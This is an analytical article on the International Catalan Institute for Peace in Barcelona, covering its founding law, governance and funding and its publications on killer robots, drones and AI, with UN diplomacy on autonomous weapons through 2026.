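# The International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP) and its work on killer robots

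## How the institute was created and what the law lets it do

The International Catalan Institute for Peace (Institut Català Internacional per la Pau, ICIP) is a public peace institute in Barcelona. The Parliament of Catalonia created it by law in December 2007 to do research, promote a "culture of peace" at home and give Catalonia a part in peacemaking abroad. It has sixteen staff and a budget of just under two million euros a year. Most of its work has little to do with weapons. It runs projects on political dialogue in Catalonia, the families of disappeared people in Mexico and the memory of past conflicts. Only a small part of its work is on killer robots, and much of that was done by other people and published or paid for by ICIP.

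A killer robot, or autonomous weapon, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The person who activates the weapon decides roughly where and when it will operate, and its sensors and software determine what it hits. Campaigners object that this takes the decision to kill away from people. They call for "meaningful human control", under which a person effectively decides on each use of force. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to target only military objectives (distinction) and to cause no civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect (proportionality). Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether software can make either judgement.

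Drones are different from autonomous weapons, though people often confuse the two. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, and a human operator usually decides when it fires, perhaps from thousands of kilometres away. In an autonomous weapon, software picks the target. Some drones do this and so count as autonomous weapons, but an autonomous weapon doesn't have to fly.

Stop Killer Robots, launched in April 2013, is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the UN treaty under which states have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014. Only states can join the CCW. Catalonia is a region of Spain, so neither its Parliament nor ICIP has a vote in it, and ICIP can act on killer robots only through research, public opinion, advice or support for others.

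### From the peace movement to a law

The institute has its origins in a law on fostering peace that the Catalan Parliament passed in 2003 with the support of every parliamentary group. The preamble to the 2007 law that created the institute, which ICIP published in English as *Law International Catalan Institute for Peace* (2009), describes the 2003 law as a response to the demands of the peace movement. The movement had opposed Spain joining NATO, held mass demonstrations against the Gulf War and protested in February 2003 against Spain's part in the war in Iraq. The preamble also credits it with making Catalans think about disarmament, nuclear weapons and military spending, and gives the new institute the aim of abolishing war as a means of resolving conflicts.

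The 2003 law provided for two bodies. The first was the Catalan Council for the Fostering of Peace, a consultative body that includes public administrations, parliamentary groups and peace organisations. It started work in 2005. The second was an international peace institute, though the law allowed a different structure if that suited the purpose better. Badia i Cardús, in *L'Institut Català Internacional per la pau, una nova realitat*, described how the Generalitat, the Catalan government, began work on the institute in 2004. It commissioned a study of peace centres around the world from Fundació per la Pau (FundiPau), a campaigning organisation, then appointed a committee of experts and drafted a bill. Catalonia's new Statute of Autonomy, which voters approved in 2006, added a general duty to promote a culture of peace. Parliament passed the bill on 28 November 2007, and it became Law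 14/2007 of 5 December.

Badia i Cardús ran the Generalitat's office for peace and human rights, so his picture of a broad and happy consensus is an insider's view. His account of the institute's design is still useful. He counted about fifty peace research institutes already in the world and had to explain why Catalonia needed another. He argued, in part, that a region without a state could be bolder than states in rethinking security, with less emphasis on the military. He also wanted ICIP to be an umbrella organisation that supported existing groups without duplicating their work. An institute built on that plan will naturally publish and fund other people's work, which partly explains the mix of authors in its output on killer robots.

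### What the institute may do

The text now in force is BOE's *Ley 14/2007, del Instituto Catalán Internacional por la Paz* (2007), the consolidated version in Spain's official gazette, with amendments up to March 2017. Article 1 makes ICIP a public body with its own legal personality, which acts "with full independence" from public administrations, private bodies and non-profit organisations. This independence applies equally to the government and to campaign groups, so ICIP may support a campaign group while remaining independent of it.

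Article 2 lists the principles that govern the institute's work, and its stated purposes include disarmament, human security, the peaceful resolution of conflicts and the defence of human rights. The law's articles mention no particular weapon, and the preamble mentions only nuclear weapons. ICIP can therefore work on autonomous weapons without special permission, but it is not required to.

ICIP's functions under article 3 include giving support and advice to organisations, initiatives, campaigns and activities that need it, and encouraging the work of the peace movement, universities and international organisations (point g). The institute also advises Parliament, the Government and other public administrations on their peace policies (point h). A campaign probably could not use point (g) to sue for money or a public endorsement, since it describes a function of the institute. But its mention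 of campaigns gives ICIP a legal justification for helping people lobby for a treaty, which is unusual for a publicly funded institute. Other points let ICIP do research or support existing research centres, educate the public, and mediate in violent international conflicts.

A later amendment added point (k), which covers scholarships, subsidies and prizes, to the 2007 law. ICIP could arguably have funded others before the amendment removed the doubt, since the original law already mentioned support for research centres and had a catch-all clause for anything else that served ICIP's purposes.

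The Government can entrust peace work to ICIP, but only through an agreement that the institute's board has approved. ICIP needs the Government's authorisation to set up or join a consortium, foundation or company, but not for ordinary contracts and agreements with other organisations.

### Who governs it

A board of ten members, the Junta de Govern, runs the institute. Parliament elects seven of them and the Government names three. The board was larger at first, and the rules for electing it were looser:

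| | Law as passed in 2007 | Law as amended to March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Board members | 12 | 10 |
| Elected by Parliament | 9 | 7 |
| Named by the Government | 3 | 3 |
| Candidates the Council proposes for a full board | 12 to 20 | 10 to 15 |
| Special majority in Parliament | none | two thirds, with at least three groups in favour |

The cut to ten board members most likely came with Law 11/2011, on restructuring the public sector. ICIP (2013) cited that law when it reported the first election to produce the smaller board, and a transitional provision in the consolidated text requires Parliament to apply the new numbers at the first partial renewal. All the lost seats were Parliament's, so the Government's share of the board rose from a quarter to three tenths. But the two-thirds rule reduces the Government's influence, because a governing majority can no longer fill Parliament's seats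 by itself.

In that election, on 6 November 2013, the Council put forward six people for three seats. Three parliamentary groups, CiU, ERC and the PSC, proposed the lawyer Magda Oranich, Alfons Banda of FundiPau and Antoni Pigrau, a professor of international law. Banda and Pigrau were already on the board and began second terms. The chamber approved the three by 101 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, well above the 90 votes that make up two thirds of its 135 seats. In the next vote for which ICIP gave figures, in October 2019, Parliament chose four members from eight candidates by 91 votes to 35, one vote more than two thirds of the chamber.

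Parliament can choose only from the Council's list, which has at times been short. In February 2025 the Council offered five names for three seats. Candidates must have recognised standing and experience in fields such as research, international law or the promotion of peace. This favours the circle of academics and activists from which the Council draws some of its members. People from FundiPau have sat on the board from the start.

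Members serve five-year terms, with at most two in a row, and about half of the board seats that Parliament fills come up for election every two and a half years. Parliament cannot recall the people it has elected. They leave only when their term expires, or through resignation, death, incapacity, incompatibility or a criminal conviction. None of the seven may hold senior office in a public administration, and a seat on the board is incompatible with being a minister, a member of any parliament or a town councillor.

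The board elects its president from the seven members chosen by Parliament, so the three chosen by the Government are ineligible. The president has the casting vote in a tie. The board also appoints the director, on the president's proposal and after an open competition, and can dismiss them. The director is automatically second vice-president of the Council, which proposes candidates for that same board. One vice-president among many members probably cannot control the list of candidates, but the arrangement is closer than the talk of independence suggests.

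### How far the independence goes

The law gives Parliament's seven board members strong formal protection. They cannot be senior officials, they take instructions from nobody, and they outnumber the Government's three members on a board that decides by simple majority. The Government's members are also formally free of instructions, but they can be senior officials. At the end of August 2026, ICIP's *La Junta de Govern* listed two serving officials among them: Andrea Costafreda, director general for development cooperation, and Agustí Fernández de Losada, secretary for European, multilateral and cooperation affairs. The third, Blanca Garcés, is a migration researcher at the think tank CIDOB. All three were new since November 2024, when ICIP still listed other Government appointees. Officials who work on external policy are in an awkward position when they vote "without instructions" on a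 peace institute's plans, although the Government's three members cannot carry a decision on their own.

Money is the weaker point. Each year ICIP drafts a budget, which the Government must include as a separate item in the Generalitat's general budget, but the law sets no minimum sum. The law also allows donations, fees and income from publications, but these bring in very little. ICIP took in €1,828,897 in 2025, 99.34% of it from transfers, according to its annual report (ICIP, 2026). Fees and similar income came to €6,014. Nearly €297,000 of the transfers were added after the initial budget, during the year, which is a lot for an institute of this size to leave to later decisions. The Generalitat de Catalunya's 2026 budget includes €1,836,100 in transfers to ICIP from the Generalitat's own public sector and none from outside it.

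A government that disliked something ICIP published could therefore reduce its next transfer without interfering with the board. The recent figures show no sign of this. The 2026 sum is about a fifth higher than the €1,533,100 that the Generalitat's accounts estimated for 2025, though only about 1% above the transfers ICIP recorded for that year. The increase seems mostly to turn the extra money of 2025 into regular funding. It also came late, in a budget law that the Generalitat de Catalunya (2026) dates to 9 July.

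Parliament also has leverage over the institute because it can leave board members unelected. Their election requires a two-thirds majority, so 46 of Parliament's 135 members can block it. The second half of the board was due for renewal in 2014, but Parliament did not elect the new members until May 2016, after what ICIP described as two years "on hold". Board members whose terms have expired can still meet and vote, but they are poorly placed to challenge the people who will choose their successors.

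ICIP must publish an annual report, deliver it to the Government and present it to Parliament and the Council. On 9 April 2026, its president and director presented the 2024 and 2025 reports to Parliament's committee on the European Union and external action. According to ICIP (2026), they told members that the institute had 148 collaborations with other bodies in 2025 and took part in 10 action networks. They also spoke of record growth in military spending and the need for alternatives to a militaristic view of security, one of ICIP's four work areas. The account does not mention autonomous weapons.

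Junts per Catalunya, a pro-independence party, asked the sharpest questions, objecting to the handling of the Catalan language in "PolsXtrems", an exhibition on polarisation that ICIP had organised. The director, Kristian Herbolzheimer, conceded that the approach had been a mistake and pointed to the 51 titles that ICIP had translated into Catalan. Junts thanked him. ICIP reported that the other groups praised the institute "despite some reservations", which it did not specify. This parliamentary oversight was fairly gentle, but it led a legally independent body to admit a mistake about an exhibition, the kind of decision that its independence should cover.

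### Staff and leadership in 2026

The Generalitat de Catalunya lists sixteen posts at ICIP for 2026, one director and fifteen employees. Few of these people work on peace policy as such. The 2025 staff list also covers finance, a library, communications, legal advice and grant management, and at the end of that year ICIP had five peacebuilding officers at work and two on leave. The 2026 budget sets aside about €858,000 for staff and €176,700 for grants. In his foreword to the 2025 report, the president, Xavier Masllorens, wrote that the institute had plenty of possibilities and, for now, only just enough capacity. A team of this size probably has no one working on killer robots full time.

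Herbolzheimer has been director since 2018. Masllorens, a psychologist and former president of FundiPau, joined the board in May 2016 and succeeded Rafael Grasa as president that July. ICIP later reported his re-election to the board, so his second term was due to end in May 2026, and at the April hearing he spoke as if he would soon leave. The board list still named him as president in late August, and on 8 September ICIP (2026) announced that he would present the institute's annual peace award in Parliament on the 22nd. It had named no successor. The law does not allow him a third consecutive term, and the board can choose a new president only from the members Parliament has elected. Oscar Mateos joined the board on the same day as Masllorens and has also been re-elected once, so he is in the same position. Under Article 7, the end of a term is a ground for leaving the board, and the article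 does not provide for members to stay on as caretakers, though Grasa's board stayed on in much the same way between 2014 and 2016.

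## What the institute has published on killer robots

ICIP's known writing on killer robots consists of two articles and an interview, all in issue 19 of its online magazine, *Peace in Progress*. The issue, titled *Drones*, came out in February 2014, ten months after the launch of Stop Killer Robots and three months before states first met under the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons. The three pieces fill 19 of the 58 pages in the Catalan edition. The issue's other main articles are about drones.

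ICIP appears to have published little else on killer robots. A 2025 issue of the magazine covers the related subject of digital technology. ICIP's working papers and its Informes series, which collects finished research and commissioned studies, may include something on autonomous weapons, but any such work has attracted little notice. The working papers that ICIP advertised in issue 19 dealt with Spanish military spending, Central Asia and the war in eastern Congo.

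### The authors and their sceptical host

Campaigners wrote both articles. Miriam Struyk and Merel Ekelhof wrote *Killer Robots: the threat we are creating*. Struyk was programme director at IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation, and a cofounder of the campaign. Ekelhof was a master's student in law at VU University in Amsterdam and an intern at IKV Pax Christi. Noel Sharkey and Maya Brehm wrote *Losing control of our humanity*, which ICIP put on the magazine's current website in 2022. Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Brehm was a consultant in Geneva for Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation.

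In *Interview with Christof Heyns, UN Special Rapporteur*, ICIP staff members Alcalde and Riera (2014) questioned Heyns, a law professor from Pretoria who reported to the UN on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Few people outside human rights circles read such reports, but Heyns's work on armed drones made headlines, according to Carnegie Council's *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales* (2019). In May 2013 he had also asked states for a moratorium on what he called lethal autonomous robotics.

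Grasa (2014), then president of ICIP, did not share the campaigners' alarm. In *The military use of drones and their use in acts of war*, his introduction to the issue, he warned against "catastrophic sensationalism" in campaigns about robotisation. He thought autonomous robots were very far off and that no drone would soon pass Alan Turing's test for telling a machine from a person. That test is a strange one to apply to weapons, because a weapon can pick a target without being able to hold a conversation. A few pages later, Sharkey and Brehm describe munitions that loiter in the air until they detect an enemy radar and then bomb it.

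At the end of his article on drones, Pere Vilanova, a political scientist at the University of Barcelona, wrote that he did not believe weapons would ever choose their own targets. He suspected that the idea appealed to people who wanted to escape criminal liability for what their weapons did. ICIP gave the campaigners plenty of space in 2014, although its president had already told readers to worry about something else.

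### The decision to kill

Struyk and Ekelhof argue that the first question is whether people want to give machines power over life and death. They draw on Heyns's 2013 report, which says it might be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when, even if autonomous weapons could obey international humanitarian law and were proven to save lives on average. If it is wrong, Heyns wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using these weapons. He repeated the point to Alcalde and Riera, saying that even with 100% compliance there would be a problem of human dignity in being killed by a machine.

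Supporters reply that these weapons save soldiers' lives, and Struyk and Ekelhof accept that they may. They also accept that robots do not kill out of revenge or anger, but they argue that a lack of emotion is "extremely dangerous" in war. They never explain why. Presumably they mean that a soldier can feel pity and hold fire. Soldiers can also panic or take revenge on a village, and the article does not address the factual question of whether emotion does more good than harm in war. Struyk and Ekelhof also assert, without citing a survey, that people generally find killer robots abhorrent.

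Heyns's objection is stronger than the legal one because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. He objects to the machine making the decision at all. The legal objection is a prediction that software cannot tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, so a machine that did both perfectly would refute it.

This strength also limits the argument, since no evidence could persuade someone who doesn't already feel that death by algorithm is worse than death by artillery shell. Civilians whom a more accurate machine would spare might also ask why dignity should count for more than their lives. Heyns did not address that question with Alcalde and Riera, and it seems to be the real point of disagreement. Anyone who thinks the number of deaths is what matters will want to see how the machines perform before deciding whether to oppose them.

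### Whether software can follow the law

Struyk and Ekelhof begin their legal analysis with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out the rules of distinction and proportionality. An attacker has to apply both rules case by case, considering the context and the motives and intentions of the people on the ground. Fighters who live and dress like civilians make this harder. Struyk and Ekelhof cite the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which called programming a weapon to apply these rules a monumental challenge that might prove impossible.

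The one opponent they name is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. As they report him, he argued that machines might discriminate as well as humans within twenty years, a period with about seven years left. They reply that "the more general belief" is against him, but they don't document this, and it would only show how many people disagree with him. They also give none of his reasons, though at least one good reason supports his view. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait for a clearer view where a frightened soldier would shoot. But the claim they attribute to him is about discrimination. It doesn't show that a machine could weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, and the campaigners' case is stronger on that point.

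Sharkey and Brehm explain the technical problem in more detail. Armed forces, they write, had three main ways of recognising targets automatically:

- Shape detection could pick out a tank on a flat desert, but among trees it struggled to tell a tank from a truck.
- Thermal imaging showed a moving source of heat, which might be a tank or a school bus.
- Radar detection found the source of a radar signal and assumed that it was an anti-aircraft site.

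Machine vision has improved enormously since 2014, so the first two points are no longer very convincing on their own. The paper's stronger argument is that recognising an object is different from judging whether it is a legitimate target and whether the attack as a whole is permissible. A system that detected tanks perfectly would not detect that a crew was trying to surrender. The paper concedes that some future discovery may solve the technical problems, but the Catalan edition is harsher than the English. The English edition calls the idea of a lawful autonomous weapon, outside narrow limits, "speculative", while the Catalan calls it pure speculation at best and pure fantasy at worst.

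Sharkey and Brehm conclude that nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons will comply with the law. No army has ever been able to guarantee this of its soldiers either, and Arkin compares the machine with a human being. Much of the dispute is about which standard is fair. Sharkey and Brehm have a reason to ask more of software, because nobody can predict how a complex program will react in every situation, and an enemy can jam, hack or deceive it. An enemy who learned how to fool one such weapon could presumably fool every copy.

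### Who answers for a mistake

Struyk and Ekelhof address accountability in one sentence, writing that without meaningful human control, it seems that no one can be held sufficiently responsible when a robot breaks the law. Heyns explained that responsibility could fall on the person who wrote the software, the politicians or the commander. But the programmer may have finished the job years before the war began, and it is hard to see how a court could try that person for a war crime. Nobody can enforce the law without knowing who is responsible.

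Vilanova's article is about drones, but it suggests a possible reply. However advanced a weapon is, somebody wrote the program and somebody decided to use it, and those people are responsible whether they like it or not. A state could turn this into a rule by making commanders answer for every weapon they activate. That would formally close the gap, but it would also punish commanders for failures they could not have foreseen, and courts are usually reluctant to convict people of war crimes on that basis.

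Accountability also matters less as the machine improves, because a weapon that never broke the law would leave no violation for anyone to answer for. Like the legal objection, the accountability objection is about machines that make mistakes, and in practice all machines do.

### Easier wars and cheaper weapons

Struyk and Ekelhof's fourth argument is that sparing soldiers' lives by using robots will make wars longer and more frequent. Politicians lose votes when soldiers die, they write, which discourages them from going to war. If robots do the fighting, the public will watch passively and leaders will have more freedom to start wars. Heyns similarly worried that states able to hit single targets abroad without losing troops would fight their enemies in many countries at once, in a low-level conflict that never quite ended.

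The mechanism is plausible, but it applies to far more than killer robots. Drones, cruise missiles and good body armour also keep soldiers alive, so by the same reasoning they make it politically easier to go to war. Heyns was talking about unmanned systems in general, and he did not want to ban drones. The argument may support tighter rules on going to war, but it can't by itself show what is special about a weapon that picks its own targets. It also implies that a government should keep its own soldiers at risk so that voters stay alert, which would be hard to justify to the soldiers' families.

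Supporters count low cost as an advantage, since robots reduce the work people have to do. Struyk and Ekelhof answer, in their last argument, that cheap weapons spread around the world, and that sooner or later autonomous weapons will fight each other. Neither side will know the other's algorithms, so the results will be unpredictable and, they believe, devastating. They give no example of how such a clash would unfold. Still, this objection does concern autonomy in particular, because human operators have time to notice that a situation is getting out of hand, while two fast programs may act too quickly for people to notice.

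Diplomats have also raised both worries. The resolution described in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists an arms race, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to armed groups among the dangers.

### How much control is enough

The most useful part of Sharkey and Brehm's article is a scale of human control. Governments were already promising to keep weapons under "human control" or a person "in the loop". The authors object that this might mean no more than pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon before its mission. They distinguish five levels:

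| Level | Who does what | Sharkey and Brehm's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Acceptable under strict conditions |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses | Possibly acceptable under the same conditions |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
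| 5 | The program selects and attacks alone | Cannot comply with the law |

They call the strict conditions "engaged human control". The operator must know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, notice anything that has changed since it was planned, have time to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to call the attack off quickly.

Sharkey and Brehm ask for more than many governments would when they reject Level 3, in which a person approves every strike and a minister could truthfully say that a human makes the final decision. They reject it because of automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. They mention experiments without citing any, though psychologists have studied the effect for decades. Level 4 makes the bias worse by adding time pressure. The law of war presumes that people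 are civilians in doubtful cases, and Level 4 reverses this presumption because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects.

The scale fits some existing weapons badly. Systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles and shells within seconds, and the article acknowledges that operators can do little more than switch them on and off. That would put them at level 4 or 5, yet the article treats them as tolerable because they hit objects and so far have mostly been used away from civilians. A ban on everything at level 5 would need an exception for them, which the article doesn't draft. It expresses more concern about prototypes such as the X-47B, an American jet that could already take off from and land on aircraft carriers. The X-47B never entered service.

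Both articles also describe Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that the US Defense Department issued in November 2012. Struyk and Ekelhof write that it allowed autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal force, although it did not rule out other uses in future. Sharkey and Brehm write that it required a human in the loop, for the time being, for decisions about lethal force. The policy was less strict than either description suggests. Its central requirement was that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Senior officials could also approve lethal autonomous weapons outside the categories it cleared in advance. Sharkey and Brehm's complaint about vague promises of control therefore applies to the directive even more than they realised. The Pentagon kept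 the "appropriate levels" wording and the senior review when it revised the directive in January 2023.

### Where Heyns parts from the campaigners

Both articles quote Heyns as an ally, and Struyk and Ekelhof report that the campaign wanted states to carry out his recommendations. But he asked for less than the campaigners. Sharkey and Brehm call for a comprehensive, preemptive ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. Heyns wanted a moratorium, which he told Alcalde and Riera would be temporary. Because international monitoring would be difficult, each state would declare for itself that it would not build, develop or use these weapons. He thought a moratorium on research was impossible, since Google's driverless car used the same technology.

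He expected the moratorium to end in either a ban or some kind of regulation, but in the same answer he said the international community understood well enough that these robots should be banned. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and there is a similar tension in his reasons. He wanted states to wait because too little was known about the weapons. Waiting makes sense if the worry is accuracy or accountability, but more knowledge could not settle an objection that applies even to a perfectly lawful machine. Perhaps he judged that states would accept a pause more readily than a ban.

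Heyns also distinguished robots from drones more firmly than many campaigners do. He saw no great legal difference between a pilot who presses a button at 16,000 feet and an operator who presses one on the ground with a clear picture on a screen. He thought drones needed rules and openness about who was killed, while for robots the question was whether to ban them. He warned that states would probably have only a few months to act, and that they would find it very hard to give up robots once they had used them. Countries are now developing and using such weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

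### What became of the ban

Struyk and Ekelhof ended their article by predicting that killer robots would stay on the agenda until they were banned. They had reason for confidence at the time. Forty-four states had spoken publicly on the subject by late 2013, and in November that year, only seven months after the campaign's launch, the parties to the CCW adopted a French proposal for a meeting of experts.

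The subject has stayed on the agenda since then, but there is still no ban. The CCW works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch (2024), a cofounder of the campaign, complained that a handful of military powers have used this rule to block negotiations on a treaty. In November 2023 the CCW's members agreed to spend up to 20 days over two years on elements of an "instrument", without deciding what kind. A month earlier the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for new international law, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots reported. An ICRC legal adviser pressed for the same deadline in Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’*.

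States that wanted to move faster turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote but resolutions aren't binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The UN report that followed, *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024), summarised states' views on the weapons' possible advantages and the concerns they raise.

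The committee voted again in November 2024, 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, and the full Assembly followed in December, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Klare explained in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that this second resolution set up informal talks in New York for 2025. Human Rights Watch cited the December vote in calling for treaty negotiations to start at once. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 29 October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, 163 states voted in favour.

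That is seven more than in 2025 but only two more than in the committee vote of 2024, so support looks broad and fairly flat. The 163 governments support talks and future rules, but not necessarily the ban Struyk and Ekelhof had in mind, and they cannot overcome a veto in Geneva.

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed in Geneva on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres, speaking by video to the CCW's review conference in November, asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

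Nations at UN talks agreed on 21 November to develop rules by 2028, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Russia's opposition had softened the text, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and activists also blamed the United States. Guterres's 2026 deadline will therefore pass without a treaty.

So far, Heyns's forecast of "either a ban or some kind of regulation" has been more accurate than the campaigners' prediction, though states have agreed only to write the regulation. He also reminded Alcalde and Riera that the CCW had dealt with landmines and cluster munitions before other states found solutions elsewhere. Governments that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one outside the CCW, but Russia and the United States could stay out of it, as they did with the treaties banning those two weapons.

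## Drones, digital technology and alternatives to military security

Most of issue 19 was about drones, and its writers had in mind the United States' campaign to kill suspected militants with them. It had been carrying out these strikes in Pakistan since 2004, and did so in Yemen and Somalia as well. Grasa told readers not to worry about robots and wanted them to look at how people were already using drones.

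### What to do about drones

Grasa estimated that between 30 and 76 states had drone technology, depending on whether the count included civilian technology with military uses. He wanted to restrict drones rather than abolish them, and suggested that states adopt a moratorium while researchers studied the problem, then add a protocol on drones to the CCW. He also wanted campaigners to find allies among soldiers and strategists who doubted that drones would spread quickly. ICIP had included the subject in its 2014 to 2017 plan and was commissioning reports and preparing seminars and a symposium.

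His argument for restriction was that a drone is not in itself a weapon, since the same aircraft can monitor crops or traffic. This was not quite consistent with his proposal, a few paragraphs later, to limit drones as a type of weapon. The CCW still has no protocol on drones. In 2016, about fifty governments signed an American-led declaration on the export and use of armed drones, but it is not binding.

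Armed drones have spread faster than some strategists expected. Jaume Saura, a professor of international law, wrote in the same issue that only the United States, and perhaps Britain and Israel, used them. Turkey, China and Iran have since supplied armed drones to many other countries, and Russia and Ukraine use small attack drones in enormous numbers.

In his article, Vilanova argues that politicians, generals and the arms industry want drones. He says drones keep a country's own soldiers alive, which helps with recruitment now that conscription has gone, and help governments sell the idea of a "clean" war. He adds that the politicians who choose such wars often have no military experience. The motives he describes are believable, but some of his evidence is careless. He cites Donald Rumsfeld as a politician without military experience, though Rumsfeld had been a navy pilot. He also suggests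 that American society would not accept 1,000 deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, though by 2014 it had tolerated more than 6,000.

### Counting the dead and judging the law

Vilanova wrote that drones killed 3,460 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013, and that at least 35% of them were civilians according to Pakistani sources. That would be about 1,200 civilians. ICIP also recommended a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, and summarised it as 381 strikes and between 2,500 and 3,600 deaths, including about a thousand civilians, 200 of them children. The Bureau gave a range for civilian deaths, and a thousand is near the top of it. Its final count, after the strikes stopped in 2018, was 430 strikes and between 424 and 969 civilian deaths, so Vilanova's estimate now looks too high.

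Data for the other countries were poorer. In Yemen the United States had confirmed about 70 strikes by the end of 2013, and the Bureau thought there might have been a hundred more. In Somalia the Bureau counted about ten strikes, with up to thirty dead.

Saura's article is the most careful of the three on drones. He distinguishes between using drones to support troops in battle, to watch an area and to kill selected suspects, and finds that only the last raises serious new questions under the law of war. The drone itself is lawful, and its operator must follow the same rules as a pilot. In an armed conflict, a civilian who continuously takes part in the fighting is a lawful target. Outside one, human rights law applies, and a state can't kill people because it suspects them of past or future crimes.

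He placed Afghanistan in the first category and Pakistan in the second, where he said 80% of American drone strikes of the previous decade had taken place. He was harshest about "signature strikes", in which operators fire at people whose pattern of life resembles a terrorist's, and about follow-up strikes on those who help the victims or attend their funerals. He wrote that these strikes are war crimes in an armed conflict and crimes against humanity in peacetime.

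Saura also argued that if the United States is really at war with terrorists, as it claims, then its prisoners are prisoners of war, and CIA drone operators are lawful targets even while driving home. His point about the operators is good, but the one about prisoners is weaker, because prisoner-of-war status generally applies to wars between states, and the US Supreme Court had decided in 2006 that the conflict with al-Qaeda was not such a war. His view of Pakistan is also open to dispute, because by 2009 the Pakistani army was fighting the Taliban with tens of thousands of troops. But signature strikes would be hard to defend even in a war, since someone's daily routine is poor evidence that they are a fighter.

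Wali Aslam, a lecturer at the University of Bath, examined the effects of drone strikes on Pakistan itself. About 370 strikes had hit the tribal areas near the Afghan border and only four had hit elsewhere, so militants had a reason to move to cities such as Karachi and Lahore. He argues that they attacked Pakistanis there and raised money through kidnapping and smuggling. He adds that the strikes pushed public opinion to the right, which benefited the politician Imran Khan. The strikes also weakened Parliament, whose repeated resolutions against them Washington ignored.

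Aslam mentions 50,000 civilian victims of terrorism and blames militants who had fled the drones for many of them. He doesn't say how many, and the headline of the article he cites for the total gives nearly 50,000 lives without specifying civilians. Army offensives also drove militants out of the tribal areas. Deaths from terrorism in Pakistan fell after another offensive in 2014 and rose again after the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, by which time the American drone campaign was over. Drones therefore probably weren't the main cause, though they may have made things worse. Aslam was right about the appeal of Khan, who became prime minister in 2018.

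### Peace in the digital age

ICIP edited Issue 43, published in November 2025, with Build Up, an organisation that works on technology and peacebuilding. The issue accompanied a conference they held near Barcelona that month. Its introduction, ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025), is mostly about social media and AI. It blames social media for "affective polarisation", in which people believe others because of who they are rather than what they say. It argues that each group now holds to its own version of the truth, and that companies that earn money from attention have little reason to repair this.

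The fullest argument about AI is Evelyne Tauchnitz's, in ICIP's *AI Risks for Sustainable Peace* (2025). She starts from the work of Johan Galtung, the Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research. Galtung called the absence of war or open violence "negative peace". Positive peace, as he used the term, also requires the absence of structural violence, the harm that unjust social arrangements cause, such as hunger in a country with enough food. Tauchnitz goes on to describe peace as a quality of the relationships that connect people, groups and institutions. Crises will always come, and whether they turn violent depends on how resilient those relationships are. She divides resilience into four parts and argues that AI weakens each of them:

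- **Resources.** AI takes over clerical, warehouse and customer service work, while many of the new jobs are temporary or need skills that the displaced workers lack. A few companies and states also profit from data taken from people all over the world.
- **Social capital.** This is the trust that lets people help one another. Ranking algorithms promote outrage, so people cluster with those who agree with them and lose contact with everyone else. Surveillance makes them guarded.
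- **Adaptive capacity.** Software that learns from old data tends to repeat old mistakes. A welfare officer who can't override an automated refusal can't make an exception for a family in need.
- **Enabling environments.** Citizens can't easily challenge secret algorithms, and governments use facial recognition against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Palestinians at checkpoints and protesters in Russia, India and Iran.

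Tauchnitz argues that if enough of this resilience is lost, a small shock can set off a spiral of violence. This is the least certain step in her argument. Her examples of violence are Gaza, the West Bank and tribal fighting in Syria, and she doesn't show that AI caused any of them. The evidence on polarisation is also mixed. Researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no measurable change in polarisation, though a later experiment on X found a small effect. Her case on surveillance is stronger, because surveillance harms the people being watched whether or not it leads to war.

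Critics of positive peace have long complained that it makes almost every social problem a question of peace. Tauchnitz's remedies show why, since a reader could support them without thinking that they have much to do with preventing wars. They include an unconditional basic income, AI-free spaces, and systems designed around care and human rights. The same is true of her examples of beneficial uses of AI, such as farming advice for smallholders in Kenya and Pol.is, a platform that finds points on which a divided public agrees.

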